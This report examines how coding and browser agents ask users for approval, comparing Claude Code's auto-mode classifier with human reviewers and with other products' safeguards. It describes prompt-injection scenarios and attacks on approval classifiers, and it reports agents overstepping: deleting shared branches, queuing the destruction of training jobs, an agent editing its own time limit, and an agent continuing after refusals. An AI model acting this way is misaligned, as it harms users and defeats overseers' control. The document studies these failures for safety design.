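Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a limited research preview on 24 February 2025, six months before the browser extension. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) describes it as a tool that takes on engineering tasks from the terminal, the window where programmers type commands. It works on the developer's own files and can run other programs, so a mistake can delete work or publish a password.

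At first, Claude Code asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* mentions a few exceptions for safe commands, such as those that only display text. OpenAI's white paper had recommended approval mainly for costly or irreversible actions, and the browser agents of 2025 asked far less often than Claude Code. If frequent requests lead users to approve actions without reviewing them, as Shavit and colleagues feared, the problem should appear first in Claude Code.

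### What the approval rate shows

In early 2026, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic interprets this as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate alone cannot show that users have grown tired of approval prompts and stopped checking them. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, such as running a test, so even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve nearly everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which does not get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it gets.

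Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they evidently read them. But they often reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because it is dangerous. Although the gap between 39% and 3% suggests that people pay more attention to plans, it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they let through.

Many users had also stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports these figures from mid-2026:

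- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.
- 62% of users had bypassed the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Some of these rules allowed any command. Many more allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same, since a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among Codex users at OpenAI.

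People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, but people mostly interrupted to supply missing context or because Claude was slow or doing too much. Such interruptions help steer the agent, but someone who is watching may still be too late to stop a command that deletes files in a second.

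Developers report similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the true level of care may be lower.

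### One dangerous command per tester

To measure whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested the classifier in auto mode, Claude Code's form of automated approval, on the same commands.

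The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two cells in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

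Requiring approval from both the user and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone, but it would have interrupted the user at every prompt.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Some commands were probably hard for both to detect as harmful, so a human check adds even less than the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% suggests.

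The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the approval fatigue that Shavit had warned of in his talk. But testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the decline.

The 17% figure is more surprising than the 5% because it means about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command before they had seen many prompts. They were poor reviewers from the start, and fatigue made them worse.

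There is good reason to be cautious about these numbers, partly because Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did best in it. Its announcement does not list the commands, so outsiders can't check whether the classifier was built to recognize that kind. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad approval. Developers protecting their own projects would probably be more careful, although the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them somewhat careful too.

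But developers would have to do more than six times better than the testers to match the classifier. The bias could easily change the size of that gap but is unlikely to close it. The study is strong evidence that people rarely catch an obviously dangerous command by reading permission prompts. It is weaker evidence about commands whose danger depends on what the user meant.

### Harm in real sessions

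Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live service's database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

These percentages come only from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, in accounts that had agreed to share data, so they do not apply to ordinary use. The comparison also assumes that the systems flagged similar shares of sessions in both modes. If they flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the overall rate of serious harm would be the same in both. Users who chose auto mode may also have been doing different work. The result is consistent with the experiment but would not be convincing on its own.

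### Fewer prompts or better ones?

Independent studies are smaller, and they suggest that what a prompt shows may matter as much as how often it appears.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In a second group, a model approved 8 harmless actions and left the other 10 to the participants. This group had fewer prompts but blocked no more of the unrequested actions (53.9%).

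A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worst. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask for approval, and when it asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. People in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so users' confidence is a poor guide to whether a permission system protects them.

Eighteen prompts are too few to produce the fatigue of a long coding session. They were also easier to judge than a shell command, because each described the action in plain language and gave details such as the recipient or the amount. Participants saw unwanted actions often, which may have kept them alert, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot a single one. Some of the unrequested actions were harmless enough that approving them wasn't clearly a mistake.

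Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested the wording of approval prompts in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. After a malicious note causes the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so a conventional prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

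Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 32.5% with a plain log of the agent's steps, and 24.2% with a version that quoted the user's original restriction and explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from having more information, and the difference between the last two rates could be due to chance.

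Better prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the detailed version and 16 with the conventional one. People shown the detailed version also rejected slightly more of the legitimate requests. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take almost half an hour, so detailed prompts are practical only if the agent rarely asks for approval.

Existing products tend to do the opposite. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives users the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval of everything, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For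 example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

Past some point, more prompts may also make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets more tired with each request, and finds that asking about fewer actions can stop more harm than asking about all of them. This is a calculation, not a test on people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers makes it reasonable to assume that reviewers tire.

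### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts Claude's actions into three groups:

1. Actions that only read, such as opening a file or searching text, go ahead. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let Claude run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because developers can normally review and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files.
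3. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking. If that check would block an action, the classifier checks it again with longer reasoning. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the quick check would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%.

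The second look also let a larger share of dangerous actions through. When Anthropic tested the system on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the quick check missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or anything Claude has read. Claude therefore can't argue for an action's approval and, as with Chrome's critic, instructions on a malicious web page don't reach the classifier. But the classifier also lacks context. If Claude tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the ID or made it up. As in the browser extension, probes scan what Claude reads and add a warning if the content looks like an attack.

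In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Auto mode should block this, because the request was vague and the deletion could not be undone.

After a block, Claude is supposed to look for a safer approach instead of trying to get around the block, as in the browser extension. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if it is running without a user interface.

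When an agent continues after a user refuses a request, it can be hard to tell whether it has found a safer method or is bypassing the refusal. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether it still respected the refusals.

### Where automated approval fails

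The classifier usually identifies dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's shared history.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, which made the user's aim clear but not how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks, and agents could sometimes edit a file to get the same effect as running a command. Of the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

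Ji and colleagues think their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually difficult cases. They did not test how people would have done on the same requests. They tested the spring 2026 version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since improved. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier during a two-week project, and the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes.

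OpenAI's version for Codex, called Auto-review, relies more on a sandbox. Codex can edit files in an assigned folder and run local commands there without asking. If an action would go outside the sandbox, such as connecting to the internet, a second agent reviews it, considering the user's intent and the possible harm. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Of the 7 denied cases, Codex found another way in 4 and asked the user in 3, so it interrupted the user 3 times instead of 720.

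Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went too far and 99.3% of those involving the main kinds of prompt injection. They warn that it doesn't guarantee security, because testers misled it into approving commands. It also can't monitor what happens inside the sandbox. Anthropic commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated.

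### From research preview to default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to turning off all permission checks, but still recommended using it in an isolated environment.

On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, the same month the browser extension adopted automated approval. Anthropic also stopped charging these subscribers for the classifier, removing one reason to turn it off. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), though some uses without a live user still started in manual mode.

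Anthropic no longer makes its strictest confirmation rule the default, and it published its evidence for the change. It also had a commercial reason. At business customers that adopted auto mode, developers who used it produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though some of that difference may be because the most productive developers switched first.

### What people should still approve

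The evidence counts against asking users to approve every command, not against human approval in general. The classifier's main weakness is judging what the user meant, which the user knows better than anyone. A question such as "Delete these 12 branches from the shared server?" is useful if it is clear and the user hasn't already answered 50 others.

Accountability is another reason to involve a person, because a user who approves an action takes some responsibility for it. In auto mode, the user may never see a command that causes damage. But a reflexive approval of a command the user couldn't understand is a poor basis for blame. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that people can oversee a system effectively only if they know what it can and can't do and observe it sufficiently. A one-line approval prompt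 gives users little of that knowledge and little opportunity to observe the system.

A record of the agent's actions would help establish who was responsible, whichever mode was in use. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record or audit log. Limits on what an agent can access still work when nobody is paying attention. Respondents also wanted to set these limits in advance, and 56.1% asked for finer control over permissions.

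Anthropic does not recommend auto mode for everything. When it introduced the system, it called the change "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

To follow that advice, developers have to switch modes before the risky step, and they may not anticipate it. In one long session at Anthropic, the classifier stopped Claude when it tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

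## How the products compare, practice by practice

The table below compares six products against the seven practices in OpenAI's white paper. It also covers takeover mode and protection against prompt injection, which are not among the white paper's recommendations. Each column describes a product as it first reached customers. For Mariner, that is the May 2025 cloud version, because only trusted testers could use the 2024 prototype.

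"Built in" means the company's own product included the practice by default, though it may not have worked every time. "Partial" means the product covered only part of the practice. "Not disclosed" means the company's launch material doesn't make clear whether the product included the practice, so it may still have done so.

| Practice | Claude computer use API | Operator | Mariner | Copilot Actions (web) | ChatGPT agent | Claude for Chrome |
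|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for the task | Partial | Built in | Partial | Not disclosed | Built in | Partial |
| Limits and approval | Left to developer | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| Cautious defaults | Not disclosed | Partial | Partial | Not disclosed | Partial | Not disclosed |
| Legibility | Left to developer | Partial | Built in | Built in | Built in | Partial |
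| Monitoring | Partial | Partial | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Partial | Partial |
| Attribution | Left to developer | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Partial | Not disclosed |
| Interruptibility | Left to developer | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in | Partial |
| Takeover | Left to developer | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in | Partial |
| Prompt injection | Partial | Built in | Partial | Partial | Built in | Built in |

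The table omits Claude Code, which is mainly for programming, and Copilot Studio, where nearly every answer depends on the employee who builds the agent. It also omits Atlas, whose agent resembled ChatGPT agent but worked in the user's own browser. The shopping example below shows the effect of using the user's own browser.

### Approval, monitoring and attribution

Every product in the table except Anthropic's API was supposed to ask the user before making a purchase, but this safeguard could fail. OpenAI's products could ask only if the model recognized that it was about to buy something, and Google warned that Mariner might not always ask.

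In a March 2026 submission to NIST, the US standards agency, Anthropic (2026) divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools it can use, the harness (the program that runs the model in a loop and carries out its actions) and the environment it runs in. Anthropic argues that the harness and environment largely determine how much damage a failure can cause. By that standard, Operator's blocklist and the virtual machine behind Copilot Actions were more reliable than either product's confirmation prompts, because they still worked when the model was wrong.

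A limit, such as the time-out the white paper recommends, also has to be one the agent cannot change. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

No product fully followed the guidance on monitoring. The white paper called for a second model to check the agent's actions against the user's goals, but the monitors that companies described at launch looked for attacks or misuse. Operator's monitor scanned the screen for prompt injections, so it was not designed to catch the error when the agent bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to find some. Microsoft's Edge preview in October 2025 did compare the agent's actions with its task, and Google announced a similar check for Chrome that December.

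Only ChatGPT agent is known to have made progress on attribution, though its signed web requests did not identify the user.

Most of the products had a stop button, but its usefulness depends on whether the agent's action can be undone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents, and may be impossible to provide when an action is irreversible. A user who stops an agent just after it places an order can probably cancel the order or return the goods, but stopping an agent after it sends an email does not retract the email.

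### Buying shoes and emailing the receipt

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a particular pair of running shoes and email the receipt to their employer. The shop already has their card on file. This table shows what each product was meant to do at launch:

| Product | Stops before paying? | Who enters the card number if the shop asks for it? | May it open the mailbox? | What if the user walks away? |
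|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use API | Only if the developer arranges it | Developer decides | Yes, unless the developer prevents it | Continues until the developer's program stops it |
| Operator | Yes | User, in takeover mode | Yes, while the user watches | Shops until it needs approval; pauses in the mailbox |
| Mariner | Yes | User, in takeover mode | Not ruled out | Continues in the cloud until it needs an answer |
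| Copilot Actions (web) | Yes | User, on certain sites | Yes, but asks before sending | Should wait before paying or sending; otherwise not disclosed |
| ChatGPT agent | Yes | User, in takeover mode | Yes; the user must watch if it uses the website | Shops until it needs approval; pauses on the mail website |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Not disclosed | Yes, if the user allows the site | Not disclosed |
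| Atlas | Yes | User; the agent can't use autofill | Yes, if the user is logged in | Pauses on some sensitive sites; email not disclosed |

Because the shop has the card on file, the user doesn't have to enter payment details, so a safeguard that hands them the browser for that step isn't triggered. The confirmation prompt is then the main protection for the user's money. In this task, Operator should have asked for confirmation twice, before placing the order and before sending the email. If each prompt appeared 92% of the time, the average in OpenAI's test, and the failures were independent, both would appear in about 85% of attempts. Roughly one user in seven would miss at least one prompt. OpenAI later reported better results for purchases specifically.

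The second prompt also has to show a draft with the recipient and the attachment, because a receipt can include a home address and the agent might pick the wrong person from the user's contacts. Just asking "Shall I send the receipt?" doesn't help the user notice either problem.

ChatGPT agent could apparently find the receipt through its Gmail connector while the user was away, but it could send email only through the mail website, where the user had to watch. According to the AI Agent Index entry for OpenAI's agent, it could also sometimes proceed when the user didn't answer a request for feedback. If the user didn't answer a question about the colour of the shoes, the agent might therefore guess, though it should still have waited for approval before paying.

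Two other Microsoft products would have handled the task differently. In the Edge preview, a user might have had to approve opening the mailbox but not buying the shoes. In Copilot Studio, an agent might run with no user present. For example, a company could build one that orders safety shoes whenever someone joins the warehouse staff, and a person would check the order only if the agent's maker had set up that step.

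The order of the two steps creates a further risk, because the agent may still be logged in to a shop that has the user's card when it opens the mailbox. Anyone can send the user an email, so an attacker could plant an instruction to order more goods or forward the receipt elsewhere. In its submission, Anthropic suggests limiting what an agent can do within each tool. An agent may need to read only some of the user's email, or pay only certain recipients. This task requires one shop, one receipt and one recipient. At launch, the products mostly set much broader limits, by website or by kind of action. Google's later design for Chrome comes closer to Anthropic's suggestion by selecting the relevant sites for each task.

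### Sorting the gaps

Each of the four kinds of divergence has a fairly clear example:

- OpenAI left out attribution in Atlas. It had signed ChatGPT agent's web requests since July 2025, but Staufer and colleagues found no other product in their index that did so, and the index includes Atlas.
- OpenAI weakened the ledger of actions in ChatGPT agent. Individual users could follow its steps, but the compliance logs for businesses recorded only conversations.
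- Google withdrew the rule that Mariner could act only in the active tab when it moved the agent to the cloud.
- Anthropic passed approval of payments to the developers who used its API.

The products also went beyond the white paper. Takeover mode kept passwords out of the model's input, and watch mode required users to supervise the agent on sites where a mistake could be serious. Atlas's logged-out mode let users withhold their accounts from the agent. Google's critic for Chrome partly solves a problem the white paper had left open, in which an attack could hijack the monitor along with the agent.

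All these extras protect the user. The products did the least to protect third parties, such as a shop that receives a fraudulent order, perhaps because users are the developers' customers.

### What developers disclose

The AI Agent Index is an independent assessment of how much companies publish. For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues used AI models to find 95 candidate agents and selected 30. Each agent had to be available to the public and able to do general tasks with little setup. It also had to attract wide interest or come from a significant company, for example one worth at least $1 billion. The list has 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms.

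Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. They used only public information and did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and 135 of those were among the 240 fields about safety. More than half of the safety information was missing, compared with about 8% of everything else (92 of 1,110 fields). Companies evidently know how to document their agents, but most of the information they leave out is about safety.

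| What the index looked for | Result among 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Results of the company's own safety tests | 25 disclose none |
| Testing by outsiders | 23 have no information |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 have one |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 have no documented default |
| Stable technical details that let websites recognize the agent | 7 publish them |
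| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 document one |

The four system cards are for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although a case study in the same paper counts only two. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Six agents presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, which works against attribution. Four agents that ran on their own had no documented way to stop them, and all four came from companies outside this comparison. Some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individually.

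The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing looks the same as one that doesn't test at all. It also describes the situation on 31 December 2025, after Operator had closed, so it can't fill the gaps in a table about launches. It shows that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft disclosed more than most, which is partly why the gaps in their products are easier to see.

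### Three explanations for the gaps

Competition is the explanation Shavit and colleagues predicted, and they expected price competition to squeeze out monitoring. By April 2025, users could switch between competing products, since AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) described Operator, Mariner and Claude's computer use as performing similar functions.

The companies kept monitoring in place. OpenAI launched Operator with a monitor, and Anthropic later stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for its classifier. The companies dropped safeguards that took up the user's time: Mariner's active-tab rule, OpenAI's watch mode and the approval of individual steps. This suggests that companies compete on convenience more than on price. Futurism had reported complaints that Operator was slow, and a rival that interrupts less often can feel faster even if it isn't.

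The evidence that competition led companies to remove safeguards is still circumstantial, because no company has said that it removed one to keep up with a competitor. The companies also did not all rush to the mass market. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* reports that Google and Microsoft were also keeping their agents in preview when Operator came out as a research preview.

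Competition may best explain the lack of attribution. Anthropic told NIST that developers should identify their agents to websites. But developers have a "perverse incentive" to hide what an agent is if identification only makes it easier to block or charge. OpenAI had reason to accept that risk because its signatures helped its agent get through websites' security filters.

A second explanation is that companies learned from use. If so, we would expect changes to follow evidence and some to make the products stricter, and there are examples of both. Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's prompts with a classifier and published an experiment in which the classifier did far better than people. Microsoft added a consent step for files in Windows after launch, and OpenAI began tightening Operator's confirmation rules after the egg purchase.

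Other changes don't fit the explanation that developers learned from use. Google published no evidence that users running ten tasks in parallel caught as many mistakes as users watching one tab, and OpenAI published none when watch mode disappeared from its newer agent. When OpenAI relaxed the default for health data, it cited users' preferences, not evidence about safety. Learning from use also can't explain why a product launched without a safeguard.

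The third explanation is that the guidance was too general to implement. The white paper leaves open which actions need approval and how much testing is enough. Later guidance has a similar weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that governance frameworks assume people can oversee agents but don't specify what oversight involves.

Vague guidance explains why the products asked for approval at different moments, but not why they left out whole practices. If anything, the vaguer practices were adopted more often. All five products that companies ran themselves included approval, even though the guidance on it left some of the most open questions. The advice on attribution was fairly concrete, down to a unique identifier for each running agent, but almost no developers followed it.

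The most likely explanation combines all three. Vague guidance let each company decide at launch when its agent would interrupt the user, and pressure for convenience then pushed companies towards fewer interruptions. Evidence from use clearly justified the change in Claude Code's case, but supported it only partly or not at all in the others.

### Staged release and its critics

Developers defend releasing agents with imperfect safeguards by noting that they release them in stages. OpenAI knew its tests of Operator had limits, so it released the product to a small group first and monitored how they used it. Anthropic first released Claude for Chrome to about 1,000 subscribers, and says that what it learned from them shaped the safeguards it built before opening the product to all paying users.

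Anthropic's submission makes three further arguments:

- Most attackers still earn more from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents. This will change as agents gain access to more valuable data, so companies should build defences while attacks are rare.
- Designers guess wrong about users. One might expect people to interrupt an agent less as they come to trust it, but experienced Claude Code users approved more actions automatically and also interrupted more often.
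- An agent that needs approval for everything saves little work, and the user "might as well do the task directly".

The first argument is the strongest, though it supports building defences early more than removing supervision early. The second is a good reason to collect data, but Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret that data. The company told NIST that oversight "has not decreased, it has moved". That is true only if the interruptions catch the mistakes that approvals used to catch, which the data don't show.

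Critics doubt that users can provide the oversight these products require. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to do it. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators get less practice as a system becomes more automated, and so are less prepared when it fails. They want developers to add pauses at well-chosen moments, and employers to rotate the people who supervise agents and train them to recognize fatigue.

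Passi and Singh object to OpenAI telling users "you're always in control" in the launch post for ChatGPT agent, which made users responsible for preventing harm. They warn that such users can become "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The white paper had raised the same concern in its example of the plane ticket to Japan.

An earlier paper, Passi's *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* from September 2025, goes further. According to a published summary, its thesis is that effective human oversight of agents is currently infeasible. One reason is the gap between the user's goal, the agent's plan and the agent's actions. Another is that agents are hard to observe at work. The thesis seems too strong for the shoe purchase, where a careful person can check one order and one email. It is much more plausible for an agent that works for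 hours across dozens of sites, and companies have been moving towards agents of that kind.

The critics' argument also exposes a weakness in staged release. A company learns from early users only if they notice and report mistakes, or if they think before approving or refusing an action. If people approve without reading, the data will make the agent look safer than it is. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the problem could compound if developers train new models on inattentive users' responses.

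Google dropped Mariner's active-tab rule in May 2025, and Anthropic let Claude for Chrome users approve a whole plan at once that November. In March 2026, Anthropic told NIST that there was still no agreed way to measure how much agent security was improving. By that account, both companies relaxed supervision of their agents before outsiders could compare the results.

A NIST centre did some outside testing, evaluating several Claude models before release and attacking their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic says this materially improved its products. A shared benchmark for prompt injection has also existed since mid-2026. But neither measures whether a user notices that an agent is about to make a mistake, such as buying the wrong shoes. On that question, the critics are right about the timing. Staged release has worked better for defences against attacks, which companies measure, than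 for human supervision, which they rarely do.

### Whether published guidance has legal weight

Someone who suffers a loss caused by an agent may want to use the developer's own guidance against it. In law, a standard of care is what a reasonable and prudent party would do in the circumstances, and a party that falls short can be liable for the harm. Shavit and colleagues hoped their practices might inform how courts think about this standard. But in a footnote they deliberately called them "baseline best practices" rather than a standard of care, and they made no strong recommendation about how accountability should work.

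The white paper's tentative wording would make it difficult to use as evidence in court. A claimant could still cite its example of an agent buying an unwanted plane ticket, which is similar enough to Operator's unwanted purchase of eggs to show that OpenAI's staff had foreseen this kind of accident.

A company's statements about its product may matter more. OpenAI told users that ChatGPT "requests permission before taking actions of consequence". Someone whose agent bought shoes without asking could cite that sentence without proving what a prudent developer would do. The company could cite its published warnings that the safeguards sometimes fail, or terms like Anthropic's, which hold users responsible for purchases that Claude makes in their browser.

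The Air Canada case that Shavit cited was about a chatbot's mistake, not guidance for AI developers. The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to intervene and override, but an agent that buys shoes would probably not count as high-risk.

If courts held companies to their voluntary guidance, developers might publish less of it or word it more vaguely. Guidance from a public body would avoid this problem. Anthropic has asked NIST to describe what people can reasonably expect of a tool before they link their agent to it, though the company opposes mandatory technical designs. Such a description would give courts a more neutral standard than any company's white paper.
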